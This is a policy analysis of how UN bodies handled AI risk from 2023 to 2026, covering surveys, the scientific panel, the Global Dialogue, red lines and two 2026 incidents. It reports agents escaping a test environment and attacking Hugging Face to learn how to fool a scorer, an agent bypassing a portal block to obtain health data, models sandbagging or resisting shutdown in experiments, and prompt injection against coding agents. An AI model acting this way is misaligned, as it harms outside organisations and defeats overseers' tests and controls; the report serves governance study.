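*New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts also considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but thought others had the most responsibility for dealing with them. The summary describes this as a problem of incentives, since those best placed to prevent a harm may not suffer from it.

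### More than 1,500 submissions

Organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 invited written submissions beforehand and received more than 1,500. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. IT-Online reports that more than 500 submissions supported continuing the process after July, a rare point of agreement among the groups.

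The ranking depended heavily on the choices the form offered. The OECD's answers (2026) show that respondents could choose up to four of seven themes from the General Assembly's resolution. One theme was "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but none was catastrophic risk. A respondent worried about loss of control might have chosen the safety theme, the one on human oversight, or both. Another might have chosen safety because chatbots had harmed children. The submissions show wide support for safety in general, but not how many respondents had extreme harm in mind.

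The documents behind these counts vary in content. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for agreed "red lines", or uses of AI that governments would treat as unacceptable, citing risks to human rights, democracy and the well-being of society. Mass killing would surely cross any such line, but the passage does not single it out, and governments could satisfy the request by banning social scoring.

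Some respondents also based their answers on what they could contribute, as the OECD said it had done. This is a sensible way for an organisation to answer, but it gives the UN more information about existing expertise than about danger. A risk that hardly any organisation has a mandate to address will look unimportant in the results, because hardly any will offer to work on it.

The respondents also selected themselves, and a campaign group with a policy team is more likely to answer such a call than an overworked ministry or a person with no internet connection. Even if all 193 UN members had replied once, more than 1,300 submissions would have come from others. Civil society groups sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The preference for safety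 is therefore unlikely to have come only from Western organisations.

### Where the counts and the surveys agree

The white paper's inventory and survey both give a lot of space to discrimination, inequality and access to technology, and very little to extreme harm. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both came from the same questionnaire. An organisation that works on children's rights would naturally list texts on children's rights and name a related danger as urgent.

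The Pulse Check is more independent, and it also put inequality and discrimination well above loss of control, so the pattern is less likely to be only an effect of the UN's mandates. But three-quarters of the experts were concerned about AI in armed conflict, and nearly as many about malicious use by groups such as terrorists, while neither subject was among the leading answers in the UN's own survey. One explanation is that the experts named what worried them, while the organisations named what they thought the UN should work on.

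Hung and colleagues found that the social and economic effects of AI got little attention in US federal texts, although UN organisations put the digital divide near the top of their priorities. Each set of documents seems to reflect its writers' concerns, so a count from one country or organisation should not be treated as a measure of the world's priorities.

Hung and colleagues also compared their count with the Delphi study's ratings of how vulnerable different sectors are to each risk. They converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mentioned the sector. For example, if experts rated finance 4 out of 5 for some risk, the converted rating would be 0.75, and if a fifth of the documents on that risk mentioned finance, the difference would be 0.55. Finance and healthcare received relatively little coverage for their vulnerability.

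The subtraction helps identify sectors that deserve a closer look, but the two quantities have no common unit. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most differences will be positive because few documents mention every sector. A bank may also be subject to strict general rules that never mention AI.

The evidence suggests that UN organisations have many texts that touch on AI but rarely treat catastrophic risk from general-purpose models as a subject of its own, and few of them seem eager to take it on. It does not show that governments or experts have weighed the risk and dismissed it, because they were asked to assess it in hardly any of these surveys.

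### Why many governments put capacity first

Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI and make rules for it. Developing countries want this first for several reasons, most obviously money. According to the UN's white paper, the profits from AI go mainly to companies that build models, supply chips or rent out computing power, and most of these companies are in a handful of countries. Workers in poorer countries label data and moderate content for low pay, and some of these countries supply the minerals for the chips. The white paper cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that China and North America would receive almost 70 percent of AI's economic gains in 2030. Such forecasts are uncertain, but few people expect the gains to spread evenly by themselves.

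Investment follows a similar pattern. The advisory body cites an analysis of AI projects meant to advance the UN's development goals, which might be expected to favour poorer countries. Only 10 percent of foundation grants between 2018 and 2023 went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. These organisations received 25 percent of private capital, but over nine-tenths of that was in China. Computing power is even more concentrated. Tanner and colleagues quote the UN's scientific panel as saying that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent.

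Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments, getting a fair share of the benefits is the more pressing half of AI policy. A minister in a country with unreliable electricity may reasonably see being left out of AI as the more immediate danger. People also die for lack of better crop forecasts or medical diagnosis, and more predictably than from a frontier model escaping control.

Developing countries also want the capacity to influence AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs stressed the ability to develop, shape and govern AI, as well as access to it. Without trained officials, a government can hardly judge a company's safety claims or negotiate a technical treaty. Developing countries have some reason to worry about their influence, since none of the eleven states from outside the Council of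 Europe that helped negotiate its AI convention was in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for fairness in AI governance through "common but differentiated responsibilities". In environmental law, where this principle originated, all countries share a duty, but those that contributed most to the problem and have the most money do more. The Forum argues that the digital economy has extracted value from the Global South and left it with a disproportionate share of the long-term costs. Applied to catastrophic risk, the principle would put most of the burden on the countries that host frontier developers, where safety measures would also have the most effect.

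Finally, poorer countries have heard many promises of help. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked the Dialogue for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". Governments that suspect they will get a safety declaration but no money have good reason to ask for funding first.

Only some kinds of capacity-building would reduce catastrophic risk. Laboratories that can detect an unusual disease early would help, as would officials who can read a developer's test results. Faster internet and programming courses do nothing to make a frontier model safer, and wider access to powerful models could let more people misuse them. Some governments are already trying to build capacity and reduce risk together. Schwab and colleagues report that, in their sample, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers.

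## The UN's general AI bodies, 2023 to 2026

No specialised UN agency covers AI as a whole. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many governments wanted a forum to discuss the technology itself, not only its effects on patents or schools. The UN responded with a temporary advisory body, a political agreement, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting. None of these can give orders to a company or a government. The Security Council could in principle, and it has begun to discuss AI.

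### The agency that the advisers did not propose

In October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups to his High-level Advisory Body on AI. Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika of Google chaired it. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 with seven main proposals:

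- a scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for building skills and capacity
- a global fund for countries that lack computing power and expertise
- a framework for governing training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The advisers also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. They thought the most obvious gaps were that many countries had no say, existing initiatives did not fit together, and commitments had little follow-up. Lighter institutions could start on these problems fairly quickly. The advisers were also unsure how dangerous AI would become, after speaking to people who expected enormous benefits and to others who feared extinction.

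However, the advisers wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They also warned that a response to AI might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. These two points are hard to reconcile, because an agency with inspectors would probably take years to negotiate, and governments that waited for clear proof of danger would get their agency long after they needed it. The advisers did not give anyone the job of deciding when the risks had become serious enough.

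Governments took up the proposals unevenly. They agreed to the panel and the dialogue within days. ITU now runs a standards exchange with ISO and IEC, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does some of the work that the advisers wanted an AI office to do. The global fund was still a proposal in July 2026, when the scientific panel mentioned it.

### The Global Digital Compact

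The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States, without a vote in March 2024. The resolution covers only non-military systems, and it calls on states to stop using those that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, also without a vote. At that point both governments were willing to discuss civilian AI at the UN and to accept each other's texts.

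World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement on security, development and UN reform. Neither text is legally binding. According to the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the leaders wanted it to give international talks the best available evidence. They also promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General for ideas about voluntary financing.

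The Compact covers only the non-military domain. In a separate passage of the Pact, leaders agreed to keep assessing the risks of military AI. The division between civilian and military AI is therefore older than the Panel and the Dialogue, but at first it only defined the Compact's scope.

### How the non-military limit grew

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution that would set up the Panel and the Dialogue. Successive drafts made the limit to non-military AI stricter. In June 2025, the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and leaves out military development and use. The fourth draft, dated 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and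 the Dialogue".

That phrase remained in resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August. Under the second draft, the scientists could have argued that the Compact's scope did not restrict what they studied, but the adopted wording rules out that argument. The drafts do not explain the change. Countries with advanced armed forces had an obvious interest in it, and some supporters of the talks on autonomous weapons may have wanted to avoid a forum competing with the CCW.

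The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) applies the limit by leaving out autonomous weapons and all other military uses of AI. It also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to the extent that it concerns the military domain, but it discusses misuse by private groups. The first two rows of the table follow from the Panel's reading of the limit, and the others apply the limit's wording to cases the Panel does not discuss.

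| Case | Can the Panel assess it? |
|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen | Yes |
| An army uses the same model for the same purpose | No |
| A company loses control of a model in its own data centre | Yes |
| An armed force loses control of a military system | No |
| Software advises a president on whether to launch nuclear weapons | No |
| A government's hackers use a model against a foreign power company in peacetime | Unclear |

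These distinctions are awkward for a scientist, because a model's skill in biology is the same whoever uses it. The Panel can review a laboratory test of that skill, and a defence ministry can read the result. But the Panel cannot examine how armed forces would use the skill, or how fear of a rival's military AI might lead a government to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. The Panel's warning of a "race to the bottom" among companies and countries comes close to the second subject, but does not mention armed forces.

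### The vote on the Panel's members

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote, so no government objected strongly enough to demand one. But according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. Guterres's office had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates.

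In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint all 40 members of the scientific panel on AI for three years. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

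The United States argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. It also feared that authoritarian governments would use international bodies to spread their own model of surveillance and control. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that such an important matter had been put to a vote. She argued, according to the UN summary of the meeting, that international frameworks should guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Guterres answered that the Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity.

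The charge that the Panel overreaches is weak. Its mandate is to summarise existing research, and it cannot inspect laboratories, set standards or give governments orders. The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to dismiss in general, but the Panel's membership gives it little support. Two members are Chinese, one is Russian, two are American, and most of the rest come from countries with no frontier AI developer. All have promised not to take instructions from any government. Outsiders can't verify that promise, but a few members could hardly push through a false scientific claim against more than thirty colleagues.

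The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel could lead to. A panel that identifies a danger creates pressure for rules, and many of the governments that voted for the Panel want the UN to have a larger role. The United States also has less to gain from the Panel than most countries because it already has a government institute that tests frontier models. Countries without one have few other sources of assessments that don't come from developers.

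### Three months to a first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and elected two chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its members met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. They published their preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Dialogue. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation, funded or otherwise supported the work.

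The report covers seven domains, which Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists on the UN's website:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

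The Panel addresses catastrophic risk mainly under security and governance, and in a separate discussion of AI agents. Most of the rest concerns subjects such as jobs, languages, schools and deepfakes, as one would expect from a body that answers to 193 governments. But in its summary the Panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This is a much plainer statement than anything in UNESCO's Recommendation.

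The text shows signs of hurried work in places. The summary compares American jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives the same finding but starts from 1940. Such slips do not affect the conclusions on safety. More importantly, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to agree with every point, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 40 members would have put the passages on loss of control more strongly or more cautiously.

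### What the Panel found about loss of control

The Panel treats loss of control mainly as a problem of AI agents. It argues that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as developers let them do longer tasks with less supervision. It does not think current oversight methods can manage this risk.

The Panel's report concludes that science offers no guarantee that agents will follow instructions. Its reasoning starts with the tests developers use to find out whether a model is safe to release. Some models can recognise a test, and some have misled the people examining them. A model that can do both might perform badly on purpose when evaluators look for dangerous skills, or follow the rules only while it detects a test. A good result would then be weak evidence that the model is safe. In laboratory experiments, models have also broken safety instructions to avoid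 being shut down.

The Panel adds that AI is helping to build AI. It cites a report that developers use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel considers these results a minimum for what AI can do now, because models have improved since. Some forecasters expect the use of AI in AI research to speed up progress. The Panel thinks it would also make control harder, since people may eventually have to supervise systems that can outsmart them.

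The evidence is better for the early steps of this argument than for the last ones. Researchers have observed deception and awareness of tests many times. But lying in a staged experiment is not the same as escaping human control, and researchers often design such experiments to provoke bad behaviour. The Panel does not give a probability for a loss of control, say how severe one might be, or try to settle the competing definitions.

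Governments should also be careful about treating the Panel's report as an independent second opinion. It repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including for the "evidence dilemma". The two reports agree partly because they draw on the same research and share a chair, Bengio. The Panel mainly gives these findings a wider audience and firmer political standing, since the Assembly appointed its members by vote.

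### What it found about misuse

The Panel is most specific about cyberattacks. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash a computer remotely with two malformed packets. On CyberGym, a test in which agents try to reproduce 1,507 known software vulnerabilities, the best preview models succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 22.6 percent for the best a year earlier. The Panel stresses that defenders can use the same skill to repair software, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after using such models, up from its usual 20 to 30 a month.

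Attackers can also target agents by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read. In one set of tests, attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. An attacker could therefore turn an ordinary company's own agent against the company, even if the developer had trained the agent to refuse harmful requests from users.

The Panel is more hesitant about biological and chemical weapons. It reports that AI is steadily lowering the expertise people need to develop and deploy dangerous biological agents. But it also lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the extent of this danger and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. This is a fair account of the research, but it leaves governments with a difficult choice, because the Panel does not suggest that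 the uncertainty is a reason to relax.

The report compares open models, whose weights are published, with closed ones. A company that keeps the weights private has the most power to prevent misuse, though the Panel considers current efforts insufficient even then. Publishing the weights removes almost all of that power, but it benefits poorer countries because they can adapt a model to local needs, keep sensitive data at home and keep using the model if the developer withdraws its service. Those countries are also more exposed to misuse. For example, a filter built for American fraud may not recognise a scam that uses mobile payments in East Africa.

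### Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive

The Panel may give governments evidence that bears on policy, but may not tell them which policy to choose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on global warming, works under a similar rule. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI Panel decided for itself what to publish. This helped it finish in three months and keeps diplomats from deleting awkward findings. But no government has accepted the text, so any of them can ignore it without contradicting anything it agreed to. Under the resolution, the Panel also updates the Assembly up to twice a year and hears states' views, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

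It isn't always easy to describe a danger without recommending anything. The Panel lists possible responses to poor testing, such as monitoring models after release and keeping databases of incidents, and it calls a UN platform for talks among governments, scientists and frontier developers "one promising option". It goes further when it argues that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this would rule out some models that companies already sell. The Panel does not say how much potential is too much, who should measure it or what should happen to existing models, and its mandate gives it a good reason not to.

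Guterres can be more direct than the Panel, but he cannot make governments act either. At the launch he told them "do not wait", according to UN News (2026), and said they could no longer claim ignorance. The advisory body had said that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious. The Panel could provide evidence that this has happened, but it is not allowed to recommend the institution.

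The Panel's choice of future subjects will show how much attention it intends to give extreme risks. In July it planned shorter thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and its other possible subjects included space, courts and financial markets. It did not name loss of control or biological misuse, but it left the list open.

### Two days in Geneva

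The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it. According to CADE, 163 countries sent delegations, more than 60 ministers came, and more than 3,000 people attended in total. Over 1,000 organisations from outside government also took part. For many of the delegations, this was the first intergovernmental meeting on AI in general that their country had a right to attend.

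López and Tammsaar arranged the discussion in four clusters: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. According to the United Nations, the cluster on divides covered open models, computing power and skills. This grouping suits governments that want access, but it separated open models from the cluster on safety, where delegates might have asked what happens when a model with dangerous capabilities is available to everyone.

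In January 2026 New York University's Center on International Cooperation warned against "two days of scripted national statements". Its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results for the first two Dialogues, beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier models. Ministers' speeches were still prominent in Geneva. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* set aside 90 minutes one afternoon for statements by heads of delegation, followed by a session on how the Dialogue fits with other forums.

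The meeting's formal result was a summary by the two chairs, which they published in September. Governments did not negotiate it, so it commits nobody. In the co-chairs' summary, López and Tammsaar saw agreement emerging in four areas:

- AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access
- gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still decide who benefits
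- governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together

Loss of control and weapons of mass destruction are not among these areas, though the Panel had presented its warnings about them on the first day of the same meeting. The omission shows that the Panel's findings on catastrophic risk had not become common ground among governments by the end of the meeting. It does not prove that delegates ignored the warnings, because chairs who look for agreement will leave out subjects that divide the room and keep uncontroversial ones such as protecting children.

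The chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Scope means what any new arrangement should cover, and institutional form means whether the UN should have more than a panel and a yearly meeting. These two questions matter most for catastrophic risk. A government might accept that frontier models are dangerous and still think the UN is the wrong body to deal with them.

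It is too early to look for effects on AI companies. A developer that tightened its tests in the autumn of 2026 would have had many other reasons to do so, including new laws and its own accidents, so the change would be hard to attribute to the Panel or the Dialogue.

### The Security Council's meetings

The non-military limit does not apply to the Security Council. Britain arranged the Council's first formal meeting on AI, held in July 2023. Guterres told members that he would welcome a new UN body modelled on agencies such as the IAEA. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone. Zeng Yi, the Beijing researcher who later co-led the reports for the World Internet Conference, spoke of a risk of human extinction. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI and preferred expert talks in specialised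 forums.

The United States chaired another meeting in December 2024, under President Joe Biden. In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a debate open to states outside the Council, and Bengio was among the experts who addressed it. By then the main objection to UN involvement came from the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his country rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

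On 23 September 2026, the heads of the two leading American AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they described AI as a possible risk to everyone. Companies usually give such warnings to their own governments rather than to the Council, the only UN organ that can impose duties on every state.

The UN Security Council's meetings on AI from 2023 to 2025 did not lead to a resolution, though the Council could adopt one without a new treaty. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, a non-military emergency, a threat to international peace and security. A runaway AI system that was disabling hospitals in several countries could plausibly meet the same test. But the Council acted on Ebola after thousands of people had died, and the outbreak did not divide its permanent members. To adopt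 a resolution on frontier models before a disaster, the Council would need both the United States and China at least not to veto it.

### Red lines

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on prohibitions without waiting for a new agency. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down.

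The idea has a precedent in the UN's human rights work. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist. She was mainly concerned about surveillance and biased decisions, but she too wanted to stop first and allow a system only after someone had shown that it was acceptable.

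At the Dialogue, civil society groups asked for the chairs' summary to include precautionary red lines, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They wanted bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of AI for lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. The chairs' four areas of agreement include none of these bans.

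Supporters of red lines reasonably argue that prohibitions can be easier to agree on than a whole system of regulation. Governments with very different views on privacy or free speech may still all oppose a machine that helps terrorists make a pathogen. But prohibitions are harder to enforce when they cover what a company's product is able to do. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons applies to nine governments and to a decision they already claim to reserve for people. To enforce a ban on models that copy themselves, someone has to test the models, and governments have to agree on what counts as a pass. That would require much of the regulatory system that the ban's supporters hoped to avoid.

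Under its mandate, the Dialogue could discuss self-copying models and terrorist misuse, but not nuclear command or military weapons, so no single new UN institution could adopt the campaign's whole list. The General Assembly could, since it may discuss both civilian and military matters, but it has so far handled them in separate resolutions.

Ressa and Bengio campaigned for governments to adopt binding limits, but as the Panel's chairs they are not allowed to recommend any. A sceptical government could argue that they had made up their minds before they saw the evidence. But Bengio had worked on the evidence for years before he signed the call for limits, and a panel that excluded everyone with a public opinion on AI would lose many of the best-informed scientists.

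### The road to September 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations. The Panel's next annual report will be ready for the meeting.

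The new chairs have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, who could record what they had heard in Geneva, including the disagreements. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the new chairs must hold negotiations among governments to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. To agree on a text, governments will have to settle at least some of their disagreements. The result will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

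The negotiations will give governments a chance to put catastrophic risk on the UN's civilian agenda in words they have agreed to. Even a modest sentence could help, such as a request that developers test for dangerous biological capabilities before release, or that the Panel write a brief on loss of control. States could also use the review to widen the mandate, though nothing suggests that the military powers would now accept what they kept out in 2025.

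American opposition will be the main difficulty. If the chairs insist on unanimity, they may produce a text about skills, children and cooperation that everyone could already have signed in Geneva. If supporters put stronger language to a vote in the General Assembly, they would probably win easily, as they did in the vote on the Panel's members. But the United States, home to most of the leading frontier developers, would have no obligation to follow the result.

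## Which bodies responded to the cross-border AI incidents of 2026

The UN's first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, fell between two incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI obtained non-public files from an Australian government health portal. Four days after the Dialogue, a large group of OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI says it learned of the June incident only in August, so delegates could not have discussed it.

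In both cases, companies and national authorities did nearly all the work of detecting the intrusion, telling those affected, investigating and stopping the system.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how good its models were at cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The AI agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent was behind the attack. It said it did not know which model had powered the agent and had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

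OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, an internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff found evidence implicating the company's own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. In its statement that day, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That may be true of OpenAI's own computers, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

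On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI, published a longer analysis. OpenAI had written in July that the agents carried out the attack to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for safety because a developer that believed the first explanation might only have hidden the answers better.

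The two organisations could reach that conclusion because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. But OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. An evaluator who depends on an invitation can correct a company's account of an incident, but cannot investigate incidents that the company would rather not disclose.

Only OpenAI could switch off its agents. Hugging Face removed them from its own servers but could not reach the computers they were running on. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models involved, an internal prototype.

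### The Australian health portal

The portal provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending. After the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got in anyway and obtained health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the access and 29 days after that record. (Counting from the American date of the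 access to the Australian date of the notice gives 84 days.)

The notice went to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about the flaw until 19 September. The agency's security chief was asked that day whether it had involved the institute, and replied that it had concentrated on verifying the problem and limiting the damage.

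Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay. The Signals Directorate published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), five weeks after an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian portal without anyone in the government noticing. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident at the time.

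OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to learn more before contacting those affected, but conceded that it should have told them sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

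Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. The Prime Minister's department also led a "rapid review" with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was part of the incident. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't judge how critical the review was. The Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

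| Function | Company | Outside evaluator | National authority or parliament | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion | Hugging Face in July; OpenAI, late, for the June access | No role | None before a company told them | None |
| Receive notice | Hugging Face, from OpenAI, after its own disclosure | METR and Redwood, once OpenAI engaged them | FBI, from Hugging Face; Services Australia, from OpenAI | The EU's AI Office can receive reports of serious incidents |
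| Investigate | Both companies | METR and Redwood, within OpenAI's limits | Australian agencies and a parliamentary committee | The AI Office, through binding questions |
| Order a halt | OpenAI for its agents, Hugging Face for its servers | No power | Services Australia for its portal | The AI Office for models on the EU market, but hardly for a test inside a company |

### What the law required OpenAI to report

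The United States had no law that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers fits the July attack better, but it applies only where the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. When Fortune reported this on 7 September, OpenAI had already recorded the Australian incident but had not yet told Australia.

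The EU's AI Act is much stricter. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act itself only requires them to report "without undue delay". The deadlines Fortune gives, 15 days or two for the most severe cases, come from the EU's code of practice. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported an incident involving a German wiki. But OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

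The AI Office can also investigate. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 29 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are legally binding. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model.

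The Commission has not publicly named the companies concerned. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received questions about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found both companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

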